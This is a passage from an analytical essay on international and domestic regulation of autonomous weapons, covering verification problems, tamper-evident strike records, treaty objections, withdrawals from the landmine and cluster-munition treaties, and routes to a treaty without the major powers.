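|---|---|---|---|
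| Disclosure alone | Families, other states, the public | Disputed, under the general rules on precautions | Criticism, voluntary payment, an end to the reports |
| Binding rule alone | The unit, its lawyers and superiors | The duty to assess and limit | A refusal beforehand, discipline or prosecution afterwards, or a cover-up |
| Both | Everyone above | The duty to assess and limit | All of these except an easy cover-up, plus formal complaints by other states |

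Landmine use in the war in Ukraine offers a real-world comparison. Because Russia never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, its extensive use of antipersonnel mines can violate the general rules against indiscriminate attacks but not the treaty's ban. Ukraine did join, but announced in July 2025 that it would suspend the treaty while the war lasted. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls the suspension unlawful and says Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used mines in violation of the treaty. Several states sent objections to the UN.

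The Mine Ban Treaty didn't stop Ukraine from using mines, but because Ukraine had signed it, critics could accuse the country of a specific violation. They didn't need Ukraine to disclose anything, since Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) relied partly on photographs from social media. A rule on human control would depend much more on what states disclose, because a mine can be identified in a photograph, but a photograph of a drone rarely shows who chose its target.

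### What states could tell each other

Governments can exchange information about how they review and test weapons without discussing any particular attack. A state could explain who signs its weapons reviews, which conditions its testers must cover and what result would lead them to reject a weapon. Such exchanges help countries that have never reviewed software and allies that expect to fight together, but they don't show that any particular review was good.

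The UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 in late 2025 to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI, with the United States and Russia voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Since the text committed states only to talk, their opposition suggests that even modest exchanges will go ahead without some of the most important militaries.

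Outsiders would learn more from incident reports, but when reporting is voluntary, countries that report honestly can look worse than those that don't. Suppose two countries each make 1,000 attacks with autonomous weapons. The first makes 10 wrongful strikes and reports them all. The second makes 40 and reports five. The public record would show half as many wrongful strikes for the second country, although it made four times as many. A duty to report, with a common definition of an incident, would reduce this problem, so there is a case for making transparency itself binding.

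Outside auditors with security clearances could examine test records and files on past attacks that the public can't see, then publish only their conclusions. Marijan doubts that outside evaluation is possible soon, and she is probably right about auditors from rival states. Auditors from a close ally seem more realistic, although allies may be reluctant to embarrass each other.

Confidence-building measures are also meant to prevent a mistake from starting a war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their warships should behave near each other, and their navies met regularly to discuss incidents. States could agree on similar rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft, such as minimum distances and a hotline for reporting malfunctions. Such rules concern behaviour that the other side can observe, so they work without anyone revealing code, but they would do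 little to protect the people in the lorry.

Governments keep the most useful information secret, some of it for good reason. If a government reports that its munition confuses lorries with army trucks in fog, an enemy will move its trucks in fog. Explaining why analysts chose a target may expose an informant or an intercepted phone. Governments also fear lawsuits, and exporters fear losing sales. But the number of targets that reviewers rejected last year, or the average length of a review, would be of little use to an enemy. A government could also disclose a weakness once engineers have fixed it or the army has retired the weapon. A government that withholds all of this is probably trying to avoid criticism more than to protect its soldiers.

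### Why verification is hard

Arms inspectors traditionally count weapons. That works for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. According to Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron*, 42 parties to the 2008 treaty banning these munitions have destroyed all their declared stocks, a total of 1.49 million. With autonomous weapons, there may be nothing comparable to count. Changing a setting could allow a drone that needs a pilot's approval to attack on its own. Inspectors would have to read the drone's software, and the army could install another version after they left.

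Finding a suspicious component also wouldn't be enough to show that a weapon targets people. Such a weapon needs software to recognise people, but a munition that attacks radars and aborts when anyone is within 200 metres needs the same software to protect them. An inspector would have to trace what the weapon does after it detects someone, which may depend on a few lines of code.

Even a perfect inspection of a weapon reveals little about how an army used it, because human control depends on the area and duration of each attack and what the user knew at the time. Anews notes that public information doesn't always show how involved people were in a particular strike.

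Outsiders can sometimes infer that no person reviewed certain targets. If a unit hits far more targets in an hour than its operators could have examined, some of those targets went unchecked. If drones keep choosing new targets after jamming has cut every link to their pilots, nobody is approving those targets. Such evidence justifies asking questions but rarely proves a breach.

How much verification matters depends on why a state accepts a rule. Governments that limit their nuclear arsenals only because a rival does the same need to know that the rival is complying. But most of the law of war has no inspectors. Governments make it a crime to shoot prisoners, even though nobody verifies in advance that an army won't do it. A duty of human control resembles both cases, because many governments think machines shouldn't decide whom to kill but also worry about being slower than an enemy.

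### Records and inquiries

One proposed answer is to record attacks in a way that makes any later change to the records detectable. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a version of this in 2013. For each engagement, the army records who activated the weapon, the limits they set and the evidence they had. A program calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. The army keeps the record secret but deposits the fingerprint with an outside body. If there is a complaint, the army hands over the record, and inspectors check that it still matches the fingerprint.

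A match proves that the record existed when the army deposited the fingerprint and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record was true. An officer could enter "road assessed, no civilian traffic" without looking at the road. The army could also leave out an embarrassing attack. To make omissions harder, records could carry consecutive numbers, and inspectors could compare them with the number of munitions used. If an army launched 1,000 munitions and deposited 960 fingerprints, it would have to explain the other 40.

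If the records were complete, auditors wouldn't need to open many of them. Suppose nobody assessed the possible strikes in 5 per cent of an army's engagements. An auditor who opens 59 records at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these engagements, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. A state could, in principle, allow this without exposing its whole campaign. But if 40 records are missing and they are the ones for the unassessed engagements, the auditor will find nothing wrong in the sample.

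Inquiries can find what records leave out. Investigators can compare wreckage, satellite images and witness accounts with the army's version, and ask the officer which pictures of the road they looked at. Inquiries are much weaker without access. The UN mission on Minab, for example, couldn't establish what part the software had played.

A treaty could require states to admit inspectors. The parties to the Mine Ban Treaty can send a fact-finding mission by majority vote, and the state concerned must admit it but may protect sensitive equipment and information. For autonomous weapons, that information would often be the evidence the inspectors need. Inspectors with security clearances could read the record of a strike under the host state's supervision and report only whether a person had assessed the strike. They would still have to judge from documents and interviews whether an officer had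 really thought about the strike.

### Objections to a treaty

The most common strategic objection is that rivals will cheat. An army that keeps people in control might lose to one that secretly lets its drones choose targets, and a breach is easy to hide when it is just a software setting. Frank Sauer (2021) accepts in *Stepping back from the brink* that weapon autonomy has military value that states find hard to give up in "the current arms control winter".

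Cheating on a large scale involves many people who could reveal it. Engineers write the software, crews train with it, and commanders issue orders that depend on it. Officials began to talk to reporters within months of the Minab strike. Leaks are a weaker safeguard in Russia or China, where they are rarer and more dangerous for the person leaking.

What a cheater would gain also matters. Under the two-part structure that most advocates want, armies could still use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and tanks, within limits. An army would gain from cheating mainly if it wanted to hunt soldiers automatically or search a wide area for hours. That advantage could be considerable on a front line where signals are jammed, and treaty advocates tend to understate it.

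Sauer argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unrestrained autonomy outweigh the military benefits. He cites Altmann's 2004 warning that if both sides had autonomous weapons, very fast action and reaction would create strong pressure to attack quickly. On this view, a government has a selfish reason to keep people in control, because its own weapons might otherwise start a fight it didn't want.

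Other opponents think rules are premature, because nobody knows what future systems will do and a definition drafted now might cover the wrong ones. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, proposes a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over "the use of force". Because this duty regulates conduct, its drafters needn't predict every technology. It would also cover algorithms used throughout the targeting process, so it could apply to Maven, which the Geneva draft does not cover. The Additional Protocol similarly states the principle of distinction and then spells it out in more specific rules. But without equally specific rules about targeting software, each state would decide for itself what "meaningful" means.

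Waiting to adopt binding rules also has risks, because giving up autonomous weapons will be harder once armies have reorganised around them. Activists told the Associated Press, in the report carried by WFTV, that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not yet on a wide scale. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), says that individuals and criminal groups can already buy or build some autonomous weapons. The objection that rules are premature is more persuasive for numerical standards, such as a minimum time per review, which states could put in an annex and revise every few years.

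The third objection is that limits would lead to more deaths. Autonomous weapons may spare soldiers, work when the enemy jams communications and, in cases like Wood's hypothetical command centre, kill fewer civilians than a bomb would. An army can still get many of these benefits under a rule that restricts targets, area and duration. Where the person in control would only add delay, the rule would give up a real benefit.

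Similar claims about other weapons deserve some suspicion. Russia has long argued that cluster munitions are lawful and that the humanitarian problems come from improper use, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. These weapons killed or wounded at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87 per cent of them civilians. Even if those casualties resulted from misuse, a weapon that armies misuse so regularly is a good candidate for a rule on the weapon itself. Autonomous weapons don't yet have such a record, good or bad. A treaty could therefore permit an exception to its ordinary limits only after a state had shown, in tests that others could examine, that a weapon harmed fewer civilians than the alternatives.

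### What earlier treaties show

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States and China had both developed such lasers, but no army used them widely. The protocol has no inspection system, and the United States, Russia and China all eventually joined it. So consensus in Geneva can produce a binding rule before a weapon spreads. Agreement was easier because few commanders needed blinding lasers and the ban was narrow. It covers only lasers designed to blind as one of their combat functions, so armies can still use lasers to measure distance or guide bombs. Governments value autonomy in weapons far more than they valued blinding lasers, and autonomy has no single purpose that a definition could pick out.

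The landmine ban came about after talks in the same forum failed to produce one. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but didn't prohibit them, and Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007, and states adopted a treaty banning them a year later. Opponents had no veto in either process, and the United States, Russia and China haven't joined either treaty.

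Human Rights Watch reports 162 parties to the mine treaty, while Reuters counts 112 to the cluster-munition treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party to that treaty since 2008, and the five countries that used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026 were all outside it. The record is impressive, but countries that expected to need cluster munitions mostly stayed out, so the treaty may deserve less credit than it seems to. The destruction of stockpiles is better evidence that the treaty had an effect.

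The treaties have also begun to lose members. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster-munition treaty, the first by any party, took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Each exit took effect six months later, ending with Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five countries are on or near Russia's border, and *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that they cited the "security situation in our region". They had accepted the ban knowing that Russia was outside it, and changed their minds when the threat grew. These withdrawals are stronger evidence for the worry about rivals than any known case of secret cheating.

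Still, leaving was slower and more public than closing an office in the Pentagon. At least 22 other parties expressed concern during the notice period. A country at war when its six-month notice period expires remains bound until the fighting ends, so Ukraine had no quick way to leave lawfully. The CCW is a little stricter, with a one-year notice period and a similar wartime rule.

States that leave the landmine ban treaty have to rebuild what they gave up. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland will wait more than two years between giving notice and starting production. A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might only need to change a setting on drones it already owned. The notice period would matter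 more than it does for mines, because it might be the only delay.

### A treaty without the major powers

Supporters of a treaty don't need consensus to open negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a little-used procedure under Article 8 of the CCW. Any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, currently at least 65, the UN Secretary-General must convene a conference open to all states. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, but some of them might not want to force a conference on the United States and Russia. The article also requires states to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could therefore open a conference, but a single state might still be able to block the protocol.

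No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025. It names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used the consensus rule in Geneva to block negotiations. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. If those countries are willing to proceed without the states that object, the choice of forum is not the main obstacle.

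Whether states should adopt a treaty without the major military powers depends on what the treaty is for. If the aim is to protect civilians from the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons soon, a treaty without the United States, Russia, China or Israel would not bind most of those armies. Fahad Ahmed, a Red Cross legal adviser, has said that the cluster-munition treaty needs "most big military powers". But bringing those powers in can mean losing provisions, because they removed much of the September text before accepting it.

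Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions create a stigma that influences even states and armed groups outside a treaty. The evidence from mines is mixed. Most countries gave up antipersonnel mines, but the United States, which had largely stopped supplying them abroad, sent some to Ukraine in late 2024 when it judged the need great enough. Stigma is probably weaker against a weapon setting that nobody can see than against a weapon whose victims are easy to photograph.

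A smaller treaty would also have practical effects. Its members could refuse to export components, or to let allies launch prohibited weapons from their territory. They could also agree never to assist in attacks that no person had assessed, which would matter in coalitions, where one country often supplies intelligence for another's strikes. Others besides the major powers use armed drones. Mother Jones cites a UN finding that drone strikes, some of them by semi-autonomous drones, caused more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Rules that bound the countries supplying those drones could help even if the United States and Russia stayed out.

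### Domestic law

A country can also bind its own armed forces without waiting for other countries. Belgium passed laws against antipersonnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each time before a treaty existed. A parliament could similarly forbid its forces to attack a target that no person has assessed, whether they use decision-support systems or autonomous weapons. It could also refuse to fund any system that doesn't record who decided. The Senate's draft defence act would do some of this for autonomous weapons.

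Domestic law makes verification easier, because a country's own inspectors can have clearances and the power to demand files. Unlike most foreign inspectors, they can also return without warning. Most of the arguments for keeping test results from a rival don't apply to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret. Domestic inspectors examining the attack on the bakery's lorry could find the six-hour setting even if the government never published it.

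A national law would bind only one side in a war, and a new majority could repeal it without giving other countries notice. Courts often defer to governments on military matters, and foreign victims may not be able to sue. Legislators also tend to exempt armed forces, as the European Union's AI Act does for systems used exclusively for military purposes. A treaty can correct some of this by requiring its parties to pass criminal laws, as the Mine Ban Treaty does. An officer who launched a prohibited weapon could then face charges at home if a prosecutor was willing to bring them.
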